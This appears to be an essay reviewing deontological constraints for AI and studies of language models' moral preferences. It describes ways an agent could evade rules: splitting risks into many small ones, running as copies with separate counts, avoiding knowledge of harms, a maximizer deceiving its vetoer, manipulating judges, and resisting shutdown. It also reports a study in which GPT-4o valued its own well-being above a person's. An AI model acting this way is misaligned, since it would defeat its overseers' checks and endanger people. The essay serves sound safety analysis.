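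A threshold also gives no guidance when every option crosses it. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes an AI that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction. A rule that only forbids both acts doesn't tell the AI to choose the thousand deaths.

### Barrington's rounding rule

The philosopher Mitchell Barrington tries to solve both problems by ranking duties above value while ignoring small differences in expected violations. The agent that Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, describes chooses in three steps:

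1. For each available act, it multiplies the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability and adds up the results. If every killing counts as 1, this gives the number of people it expects to kill.
2. It rounds that number to the nearest multiple of some step, n.
3. It picks the act with the lowest rounded number and breaks ties by expected value.

The table uses a step of 0.01 and assumes that the agent could also do something harmless.

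| Act | Expected killings | After rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% risk of killing one person | 0.001 | 0 | Allowed if it does enough good |
| 5% risk of killing one person | 0.05 | 0.05 | Forbidden |
| 0.1% risk of killing 1,000 people | 1 | 1 | Forbidden |

Barrington rounds the expected number of killings, so the size of a possible disaster matters. Other philosophers have proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, but an agent that did this would be as willing to take a very small risk of killing a billion people as the same risk of killing one.

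The rule also works when every option is dangerous. An agent that has to choose between killing a thousand people and killing everyone will kill the thousand. If one act carries a 5.1 percent risk of killing someone and another carries a 5.2 percent risk, both round to 5 percent, and the agent chooses the one with the higher expected value.

Barrington lets the step depend on context, which is necessary because no single step suits both small and large disasters. With a step of 0.01, the agent may take almost a one-in-200 risk of killing somebody if the expected benefits are large enough, a risk few people would accept from a driver. Yet the same step forbids an act with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people, since the expected number of killings is 0.008, which rounds up to 0.01. A powerful AI could seldom be sure that its actions carried less risk than that.

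The earlier *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) proposes a rule closer to Nozick's two stages. The rule filters out acts whose expected violations are too serious, then maximizes expected value among the rest.

### Splitting one large risk into fifty small ones

An agent could evade the rounding rule by dividing a forbidden risk into smaller ones. Suppose it performs fifty acts, each with an independent 0.1 percent risk of killing someone. Each act's risk rounds to zero, so the agent may perform all fifty. Together they have about a 4.9 percent chance of killing at least one person, nearly the same as the single 5 percent risk that the rule forbids.

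Barrington notices this problem and suggests making the rounding depend on the risks the agent has already taken. For instance, the agent could round to a finer step after the first act in a series. A simpler version would add past risks to each new one before rounding. The fifth act would then bring the total to 0.005, which rounds up to 0.01, so the agent would have to stop after four.

The designer still has to decide which past risks to add. If the agent adds all of them, ordinary activity eventually uses up its allowance. At the American rate of road deaths, an AI that drove one car would reach 0.005 expected deaths in about 37 years, but an AI that drove 1,000 cars would reach it in two weeks and would then have to stop driving. If the agent adds only the risks that belong to one plan, it can stay under the limit by describing a single plan as fifty. It could also run as fifty copies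 that each keep a separate count.

### Why Barrington wants absolute rules in AI

Barrington argues that an AI that tries to do something monstrous probably has the wrong goals. Suppose there is one chance in a million that its designers would, after full reflection, want it to kill millions of people, and one chance in a thousand that faulty goals would lead it to try. If it does try, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that its goals are at fault, so a ban on mass killing would almost always prevent a mistake. Better information about the world would not weaken this argument much, because a well-informed system can still have the wrong goals. The argument also does not depend on absolute rules being morally correct.

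Barrington next considers digital minds that gain more welfare from resources than humans do. A designer could try to protect humans by teaching the AI that humans are more valuable, but Barrington warns that one false belief leads to others. The AI might infer that human DNA makes people valuable, and then replace them with unfeeling creatures that carry it. A system with a duty not to kill could believe that the digital minds would be happier and still leave people alone.

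An absolute rule could also make learning safer. Reinforcement learning systems learn partly by trying things that may not work, and some acts are too harmful to try even once. Developers can train a system in a simulation, but no simulation matches the real world exactly. A system that followed the rule would miss little useful knowledge, since catastrophic acts are hardly ever the best ones.

Finally, Barrington thinks duties would make it easier to shut a system down. An AI that only maximizes value has a reason to stop people from pressing its off switch. Researchers have tried to adjust such a system's goals so that it is indifferent to being switched off, but this is very hard to achieve. A system with a duty not to interfere could prefer to keep running and still let people turn it off.

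All four arguments assume that the designers have described the forbidden acts well and that training has made the system respect them. In Barrington's example of the first assumption failing, an AI that is forbidden to kill people makes them so miserable that they kill themselves.

### Ronnie's revolver

Critics call an agent irrational if it doesn't maximize expected value. Barrington admits that his agent doesn't and gives an example. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at Amber, and he doesn't know whether the bullet is in the chamber that will fire.

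| | Bullet in the firing chamber (1%) | Bullet elsewhere (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies, many others live | Amber gets a fright |
| Ronnie does not pull | Many people die | Nothing happens |

Suppose the step is large enough that a 1 percent risk of killing rounds to zero. If enough lives depend on the shot, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. But if he knew the bullet was in the firing chamber, his duty would forbid him to pull, and if he knew it was elsewhere, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. So he ought to pull only because he doesn't know where the bullet is. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you should do something whichever way an uncertain fact turns out, you should do it before you learn the fact.

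Some decision theorists argue that a person who breaks such principles will accept a series of choices that leaves him worse off by his own standards. Barrington replies that the series does leave him with a worse outcome, but that someone with absolute duties does not judge his acts by outcomes alone.

That answers the charge of inconsistency, but a practical problem remains. Ronnie can expect to save more lives if he does not look inside the revolver, because the rule might forbid the shot once he knows what is there. An AI built this way would sometimes have a reason not to find out whom its actions will kill. It could avoid bad news, as China's leaders did during the famine, without breaking its rule. To prevent this, its designers would have to add a duty to investigate.

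Another objection is that an advanced system would learn to drop its duties because it could achieve more value without them. Barrington argues that the system would gain nothing by breaking its duties if it were trained in either of two ways. Developers could penalize it for taking a forbidden risk even when nothing goes wrong. For example, they would penalize it for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, even if the patient lives and his headache goes away. Or they could train two parts separately, a maximizer that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those that are too dangerous.

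Both methods have weaknesses. A system trained with penalties may still take one forbidden risk today to avoid two tomorrow. In a two-part system, the maximizer has a reason to deceive or disable the vetoer. Hibbard observed that an agent that maximizes utility under constraints will act to remove them. Barrington expects the maximizer to stop proposing acts that the vetoer would reject, but this is likely only while the vetoer is hard to fool.

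### One killing to prevent five

If killing is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid an agent to kill even when killing one person would prevent five other killings. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. The usual answer is that the duty not to kill is agent-relative, meaning it covers only the agent's own killings, as Nozick's example of the mob illustrates. In an unpublished paper that D'Alessandro cites, Chappell replies that anyone who thinks this duty important should also prefer that fewer people break it.

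Someone can accept Chappell's point and still refuse to kill. The one person has a claim against the agent who would kill her, and she keeps that claim even when murderers are threatening five others. An AI also has a practical reason to refuse. If it would kill one person to prevent five killings, anybody could make it kill by threatening to murder five people. Nobody gains by making that threat to an AI known to refuse.

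It is less clear what an agent should do about its own future violations. Some philosophers think that a person should kill once now if this is the only way to keep herself from killing five people later. Barrington's rule seems to require the same, because it scores each outcome by how well the agent keeps its duties, and killing once violates them less than killing five times. To avoid this result, a designer would have to make the system count only the killings it would commit through its present act.

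An AI that tries to prevent its own future violations must also work out which future systems count as itself. D'Alessandro compares a slightly modified successor to a patient who wakes up after brain surgery, and thinks the original might feel responsible for what the successor does. Copies are harder to classify because philosophers disagree about whether a person who split into two would survive as both.

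Absolute rules are hardest to defend when very many lives are at stake. Defenders can soften them in two ways. On the threshold view, only results count once the stakes pass some limit. If the limit is a million lives, a planner may kill 900,000 people to save a million. On the moderate view, the reasons against harming always weigh more than the reasons for helping, by some fixed factor. If the factor is 1,000, the planner may kill at most 1,000 people to save a million. The moderate view is much safer, but under either view a planner can wrongly conclude that a killing is justified if it overestimates how many people it will save.

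### How avoiding harm could endanger everyone

The moderate view depends on a harm-benefit asymmetry, the principle that causing a harm is much worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. D'Alessandro argues that a powerful AI could reach catastrophic conclusions from this principle, even though it sounds cautious.

His main example is anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pleasure and pain. If causing pain is a form of harm, and harm is permissible only when the benefits are far greater, then having a child is permissible only if the child's life will contain far more good than bad. If the required ratio is ten to one, a life with three times as much good as bad fails the test, although most people would be glad to live it. The argument from the asymmetry doesn't require the assumption that most lives are very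 bad, which the philosopher David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist, makes.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's paralysis argument, published in 2021, goes further. Even a trip to the shops slightly changes when other people conceive children, and so changes which children come to exist. The shopper therefore helps cause everything those children will suffer and every harm they will do. She also helps cause many benefits, but probably not enough to outweigh the harms by the required factor. If she stays at home, other children will suffer instead, but she will only have allowed that suffering. It follows that she should do as little as possible.

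Mogensen and MacAskill meant this conclusion as a challenge to deontologists and did not endorse it. D'Alessandro thinks the philosopher Unruh has the correct reply, which is that when an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The shopper may go because her trip does not make any particular person more likely to suffer.

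An AI that accepted anti-natalism might simply refuse to help or switch itself off. D'Alessandro describes two worse possibilities. If the AI expected people to use it to settle other galaxies, it might regard creating all those future people as its own wrongdoing. It could then decide that disabling about 10¹⁰ people now was a lesser wrong than helping to create 10²³ or more who would suffer. Or it could persuade people to stop having children, without disabling anyone itself. It would need to convince only a few leaders who could influence or coerce the rest.

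He also finds problems in other versions of deontology. If nobody may impose serious harm on someone without consent, parents may not have children, because the unborn cannot consent. Some followers of Taurek, who denied that the numbers should count, would settle a conflict between two groups by flipping a coin weighted by their sizes. If an AI had to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, this method would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

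D'Alessandro makes a strong case against giving a powerful AI a complete moral theory and trusting it to follow that theory wherever it leads. His case is weaker against a short list of forbidden acts, like those some developers now give their models. Anti-natalism follows from a general principle about causing harm, not from a ban on killing people or sterilizing them by force, and such a ban would forbid some of the measures he fears an anti-natalist AI would take.

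He anticipates this reply and gives two answers. First, nobody has found an uncontroversial way to apply absolute bans to risky acts, and the problem with Barrington's step supports this point. Second, a theory that requires the AI to oppose all procreation would conflict with a ban on opposing it. But they conflict only if the AI already accepts the theory. An AI that maximized welfare subject to a few bans would not hold such a theory, although it would have a strong incentive to find gaps in the bans.

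The paralysis argument does show that even a short ban needs careful wording. If "killing" included every death an act contributed to through a long chain of events, the expected number of deaths would never round to zero. A usable ban must cover only the deaths that the system causes fairly directly, and it must define "directly".

### Human rights as constraints

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose drawing on lawyers' long experience in defining forbidden acts. They want AI systems to respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference. Examples are the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They leave out positive rights, such as the right to health care, because providing these is mainly the job of governments. They think countries with very different values could agree on a core list, since nearly all already punish murder, assault and theft.

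A phrase such as "the right to life" is too vague for a computer to apply, so the proposal counts an act as complying with human rights if a designated court or commission would rule that it does. The AI learns from past cases, laws and human feedback to predict these rulings. It then estimates how likely a plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be. It blocks plans above a low threshold of risk and counts any remaining risk against the plans it allows.

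The size of that penalty determines how much risk of a violation the system will accept. Let R be the most that the system can earn from its task and K the penalty for violating a right. A plan with probability q of violating a right has an expected reward of at most R − qK, and doing nothing earns zero, so the system may accept any q below R/K. To keep the risk below one in 1,000, K must be at least 1,000 times R. Bajgar and Horenovsky instead set K at R/p, where p is the probability with which the system should respect the right. This seems to be a slip. With p at 99.9 percent, K is barely larger than R, and without the separate block the system would accept almost any risk of a violation for the full reward. Setting K at R/(1 − p) gives the intended result.

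The calculation also requires an upper limit on R, because a large enough reward would outweigh any finite penalty. But capping the reward changes which gambles the system prefers. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible and prefers a 25 percent chance of 1,000 to a 50 percent chance of 100. If the capped reward is 99 for 1,000 descendants and 90 for 100, the first gamble has an expected reward of about 25 and the second 45, so the system chooses the second, against its owner's preference.

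A more serious drawback of relying on judges is that the AI would protect people only as well as the judges it imitates. Courts let governments limit most rights when the public interest is strong enough, with rare exceptions such as the ban on torture. A system that predicted American courts perfectly in 1927 would have classified Carrie Buck's sterilization as permissible. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that past rulings contain the biases of their time, and they want the list of rights and its interpretation to change as societies do.

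A capable system may also obey the rule while defeating its purpose. When a rule blocks its best plan, the system looks for the most similar plan that the rule doesn't literally forbid, which AI researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. A robot told to keep a house clean without hurting the people who live there could lock them out. Human officials do this too. When no law in India allowed forced sterilization, many officials withheld pay or housing to pressure people into being sterilized.

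Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore advise against having one part of the system pursue a goal while a separate part blocks it, as Barrington's maximizer and vetoer do. They would train the whole system to care about both the task and people's rights, and state the rights generally enough to cover unforeseen substitutes. If the system is unsure whether a plan is permissible, it would choose a clearly acceptable one or ask a person.

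A general rule leaves more for the judges to decide, which gives the system a reason to manipulate them. As a partial remedy, Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that the system write down each plan with a prediction of its consequences, and that a random draw decide whether to carry the plan out. If the system acted, people would check the prediction against what happened. If it did not, later judges with better tools would evaluate the plan, and the system could not have influenced them by acting on it. The method would be hard to use in an emergency, and Bajgar and Horenovsky regard the problem as unsolved.

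### A simulated rescue

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares several decision rules in a computer simulation. In each of 1,000 random scenarios, a rescue vehicle moved around a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user assigned it one victim to save. The vehicle could carry only two people at once, and any victim it did not reach within 45 units of time was lost.

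The researchers wrote five programs to drive the vehicle. The obedient one went straight for the assigned victim. The utilitarian one also made detours to nearby victims when this raised its score. The score gave 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracted points for deaths, hazards and time. The rule-bound program stayed out of hazard zones and made no detours. The combined program made detours but stayed out of the zones. The "dutiful" one also stayed out of the zones, but it made at most one detour, and only if it could still save the assigned victim.

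The table shows how often each program saved the assigned victim when hazard zones did not slow the vehicle.

| Program | Makes detours | Avoids hazard zones | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63% |
| Rule-bound | No | Yes | 81% |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | 51% |
| Dutiful | Only if the assigned victim can still be saved | Yes | 81% |

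In this version, obeying the rule about hazards led to the assigned victim's death in 19 percent of scenarios. But when the researchers made each move into a hazard square take six units of time instead of one, the rule-bound program saved the assigned victim 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the obedient program, which kept driving into those squares. A firm rule can therefore improve results when the acts it forbids are usually bad ideas anyway.

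The combined program shows that a rule does little to protect people it doesn't cover. It never entered a hazard zone, but it failed to save the assigned victim in 49 percent of scenarios, compared with 19 percent for the rule-bound program. The difference comes from the combined program's detours, which its rule didn't limit. The dutiful program had a limit on detours and also rescued more people on average, 1.54 compared with 1.36.

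With slow hazard zones, the dutiful program rescued more people than any other, including the utilitarian one. The utilitarian program planned only as far as picking up the next victim, and did not account for the chance that the detour might leave its assigned victim to die. A utilitarian program that planned far enough ahead could have taken the dutiful program's route, so the result is evidence against short-sighted maximizing rather than maximizing in general.

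The simulation also provides little evidence about rules against harming people. Its only rule concerned hazard zones, and entering one injured nobody. To test a side constraint against killing, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues would have to add scenarios in which the vehicle could reach several victims in time only by running somebody over.

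## What current AI models are told to do and what they do

The programmers of the rescue vehicle wrote its decision rule in code. Companies cannot do this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models learn their behavior from huge amounts of text and further training. Developers instead describe the behavior they want in ordinary prose and train the model toward it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such descriptions, called the constitution for Claude and the Model Spec for OpenAI's models. Neither company tells its models to maximize humanity's welfare, and both prohibit some actions absolutely.

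### The absolute rules

Anthropic released Claude's current constitution on January 21, 2026. The 84-page document covers the company's general-purpose models and is written primarily for Claude itself, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank Claude's responses, and that it relies more on principles than on rigid rules. Anthropic kept a few absolute rules, which it calls hard constraints.

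OpenAI's nearest equivalents are the "red-line principles" in the October 2025 revision of its *Model Spec*. Its *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenage users and how models handle false premises. The notes mention no change to the red lines.

| What the model must not help with | Hard constraint for Claude | OpenAI red line | Mainly guards against |
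|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Mass harm |
| Highly damaging cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Mass harm |
| Attacks on power, water or financial systems | Yes | As terrorism | Mass harm |
| Killing or disempowering much of humanity | Yes | As genocide or loss of human control | Mass harm |
| Seizing extreme and illegitimate power | Yes | In part | Mass harm |
| Undermining the developer's ability to correct its AI | Yes | No, but a separate rule forbids it | Mass harm |
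| Persecution and mass surveillance | No | Yes | Both |
| Sexual abuse of children | Yes, for abuse images and text | Yes | Harm to one person |
| Torture, human trafficking and forced labor | No | Yes | Harm to one person |

The ban on attempts to "kill or disempower" humanity drew the most attention, for example in Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026).

All of Claude's hard constraints limit its own acts. Claude may not help anyone build a biological weapon, but it has no duty under this rule to stop others from building one. These are side constraints in Nozick's sense, and Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing. Anthropic also wants Claude to obey them even if obeying now would predictably lead somebody to retrain it to break them later. Claude therefore may not commit one violation to prevent several later ones, although Barrington's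 rounding rule seems to require this. The constraints apply when Claude knows that it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely, but not when there is only a remote chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic gives no number for "quite likely".

OpenAI takes on a duty to prevent harm but does not give that duty to its models. The company promises not to allow certain uses, monitors its services, and may report imminent threats of violence to the police. Its models may not appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, and they "should never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity" unless someone explicitly instructs them to. This is the clearest rejection of an aggregate objective in either document, but the exception matters because a government could give that instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that parts of the spec are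 public commitments about training and deployment, which go beyond what can be measured in a model's behavior.

OpenAI tells its models to do nothing if two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. This is usually safe for a chatbot but much less safe for a system already driving a car or running a power grid, where doing nothing can also kill people.

### Harm to one person

Only one of Claude's hard constraints mainly protects individuals. Claude would break none of them by helping a surgeon kill a patient to supply organs to five others. Anthropic relies on Claude's judgment to prevent this. Claude is supposed to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consent, and whether Claude would cause it directly. A utilitarian would care about consent and direct causation only because of their effects, but would count the other factors for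 their own sake.

Anthropic wants Claude to keep to norms that nearly everyone shares, such as those against murder and torture, and to treat a persuasive case for breaking them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Hare gave fallible people similar advice. Claude also has some duties to help individuals, such as directing them to emergency services or giving basic safety guidance when their lives are at risk, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*.

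OpenAI protects individuals more explicitly. Neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override its "root" rules. These are mostly prohibitions, and some forbid causing direct physical harm to people. OpenAI also tells its models not to reinterpret these rules even if a user claims that "1000s of people will die" otherwise.

Neither Anthropic's hard constraints nor OpenAI's red lines would clearly have covered the historical cases. If an Indian official in 1976 had asked Claude to divide sterilization targets among districts, no hard constraint would have applied, and Claude would have had to recognize the likely coercion on its own. OpenAI's red lines include crimes against humanity, and international law now counts enforced sterilization as one when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Whether India's campaign fits that description is debatable,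 so an OpenAI model would also have had to use judgment. A request to calculate grain quotas from inflated harvest reports would probably not have broken either company's absolute rules, because the person asking would not have mentioned starvation.

OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, so their behavior has to be tested separately.

### Questionnaires and trolley problems

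Psychologists use the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to separate two attitudes that utilitarians combine. Five of its statements concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could help others greatly. Four concern instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage so that more people survive. Someone who wants the greatest good for everyone but accepts limits on what may be done to individuals to achieve it would score high on the first set and low on the second.

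*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 on these statements. Each model rated its agreement from 1 to 7, ten times for each of six wordings. Some wordings reversed the scale to cancel out any tendency to pick high numbers. The table compares some of the models with 282 people from an earlier study.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
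|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Of the eleven models that answered the questions about harm consistently, ten accepted harm less than people did, though one only barely. Most models also favored impartial beneficence more than people did. The three most capable models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, did not, so it was mainly the smaller models that combined unusual altruism with unusual aversion to harm. Marraffini and colleagues got similar results with 90 new statements.

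Developers train models to avoid endorsing violence, and a model with that training tends to answer no when asked whether innocent people must die. Its answer is weak evidence of what it would do if a harmful plan came up during a task and nobody described it as a moral question.

In a trolley problem, several people will die unless someone diverts the danger toward fewer people. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 variations in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. When the groups differed in size, a model scored 1 if it always saved the larger group and 0 if it always saved the smaller. The average was 0.64 when models chose first and explained afterwards, and 0.79 when they reasoned first. Models specially trained to reason scored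 higher still. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58, and a version of it trained to reason scored 0.87.

The researchers also had another AI model sort the reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving the most lives, and deontological ones, such as protecting the vulnerable. When models reasoned before choosing, consequentialist reasons were 5 percentage points more common than deontological ones. When models explained their choices after making them, the gap was 23 points, even though those choices saved fewer people. A model's explanation of a decision is therefore a poor guide to how it decided.

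A high score doesn't show that a model would sacrifice people. Somebody dies whichever group the model picks, and the smaller group's deaths are not a means of saving the larger, so the choice is more like deciding who gets a donated liver than killing a patient for organs. The method also hides refusals, which are what one would expect from a model with a firm rule against killing. If a model declined to choose, the researchers asked again, up to ten times in all.

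### Models in groups

AI models can rate harmful acts as more acceptable after discussing them with each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, to rate the moral acceptability of harmful acts from 1 to 7. Each model first answered alone, then discussed the dilemma for six rounds with one or two copies of itself.

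In dilemmas about direct harm, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, groups of models gave higher ratings than single models. The odds of a higher rating rose by about 80 percent on average and about fivefold for Google's Gemma 3. GPT-4.1's ratings changed significantly only in groups of three. In dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, groups did not differ significantly from single models.

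Groups of people show a similar shift, which one study traced to paying more attention to consequences. The models' shift seemed to have other causes. Some models gave less weight to moral norms, and others became more impartial between strangers and familiar people.

This matters for proposals to have several AI systems approve a dangerous decision. Copies of one model are even less independent than the courts that reviewed Carrie Buck's case, because the copies share their training as well as the evidence. In this experiment, talking to one another made them more willing to accept direct harm. A reviewer that had not joined the discussion might be a better check.

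### Prices on lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for welfare functions that nobody had deliberately given to models. The group, which included Hendrycks, showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

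Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The chance of preferring x is 50 percent when the utility gap is zero and 84 percent when the gap equals the square root in the formula. The formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people N from each country and fitted a curve for each one:

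U(N) = a ln N + b

The model values two groups of people from different countries, of any size, equally if the curves give them equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

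These unequal values should worry utilitarians too. GPT-4o valued lives on a logarithmic curve rather than adding them up, so going from 10 lives to 100 added as much utility as going from 1 to 10. A plain sum would value the first change ten times as much, at 90 lives against 9. The researchers seem to have found a welfare function with unequal weights that no one had chosen. An official who used such a model to rank aid projects could apply those weights without knowing they existed.

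The weights may not be stable, however. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the setting in which it is deployed. The paper then tested exchange rates across 50 outcomes, in areas such as human life, animals and money, to see whether such values belong to the model at all. If they depend on the setting, a developer cannot measure them once and then correct them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

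Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This links the utilities to answers in a different format, but the models were still only answering questions.

### Training a model on a moral theory

A developer could try to choose a model's moral outlook by writing it into a constitution. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tried this with Mistral 7B, a small model that they had first trained to be helpful without any concern for safety. They wrote four constitutions: one that was consequentialist, one that was deontological and forbade treating people merely as instruments, one based on Aristotle's virtues, and one that told the model to defer to humans.

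For each constitution, a larger model rewrote answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time to rob a shop. The researchers then trained a copy of Mistral on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Before this training, more than 90 percent of Mistral's responses to a standard set of harmful requests were unsafe. All four constitutions made it much safer. The virtue model was the safest and the deferential model the least safe. The consequentialist and deontological models did not differ significantly.

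The models also evidently picked up a general moral outlook from examples of how to answer harmful requests. The researchers asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics. The consequentialist model agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological model did the reverse. The results were similar when all 500 safety examples concerned harassment, or all concerned illegal acts.

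A developer who relies on refusal tests could unknowingly release a model that would sacrifice people to raise total welfare. Consequentialists and deontologists both refuse to help with harassment or weapons, because these do harm on either theory. They disagree when harming someone would raise total welfare, and the safety test had no such cases. However, Mistral 7B is far smaller than the models people now use, and a model that agrees with a utilitarian statement may not act on it.

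### Votes to expel a member

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) came closer to testing how models act by giving their votes consequences inside a simulation. Five AI agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. After each catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56 units, so the agents can take only 28 per round without shrinking the stock, which is enough to feed four of them. The agents can write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects, and vote on them.

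Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Across all versions of the game, 17 percent of proposed laws had a preview that named an agent to expel, but only 1.6 percent of those laws passed. In the harshest version, one of 40 groups finished without anyone starving. When Rehm gave the groups a shared reserve of 100 units at the start, 11 of 40 avoided starvation, and ten of those expelled nobody. These groups avoided an apparent sacrificial dilemma by sharing out the reserve.

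Rehm then kept one expulsion law fixed and varied a short note on the ballot, collecting 5,760 votes. Under the worst scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34 percent of the time when there was no note. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Agents recorded an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of ballots whichever note they saw, so their stated concern did not predict their votes.

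An agent that volunteers to leave violates nobody's rights, so votes to expel someone else are better evidence about side constraints. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the duty note raised support for expelling another agent by only 6 percentage points, and the self-interest note raised it by 13. Support fell by 10 points when voters were told that the expelled agent would die, and by 28 when they were told that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The larger effect of the procedural requirements is worrying because officials can provide a procedure for harming someone, as Virginia did for the sterilization of Carrie Buck.

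Timing had a large effect too. In another experiment, a law that immediately expelled a named agent won 8 percent of votes, but it won 55 percent if the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. In a follow-up, a law that immediately removed an unnamed agent won 15 percent, so the delay seems to have mattered more than the name. Two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their own words, so the voters had not misread the law. Chinese planners also set grain quotas months before anyone knew which villages would go hungry. A model that helped write such rules might approve a future harm that it would reject if the harm were immediate.

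The agents in this simulation expelled other AI agents from a game, and they might treat people differently. None of these experiments gave a model an aggregate goal and control over real or simulated people's lives, then recorded whether it harmed someone to raise the total. None compared what a model said about a sacrifice with what it did when it could carry one out.

An experimenter could ask a model whether it may cut off power to one patient's home ventilator to keep a hospital running, then put it in charge of a simulated power grid where cutting off the patient is the cheapest solution. The experimenter could vary whether the model knows the patient's name, whether the harm comes now or next week, and whether copies of the model have approved the plan. The result would mean little if the model behaved better because it recognized a test. OpenAI tells its models to act as if the effects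 of their actions are real even when they are probably in a simulation, but the experimenter would have to check whether they do.
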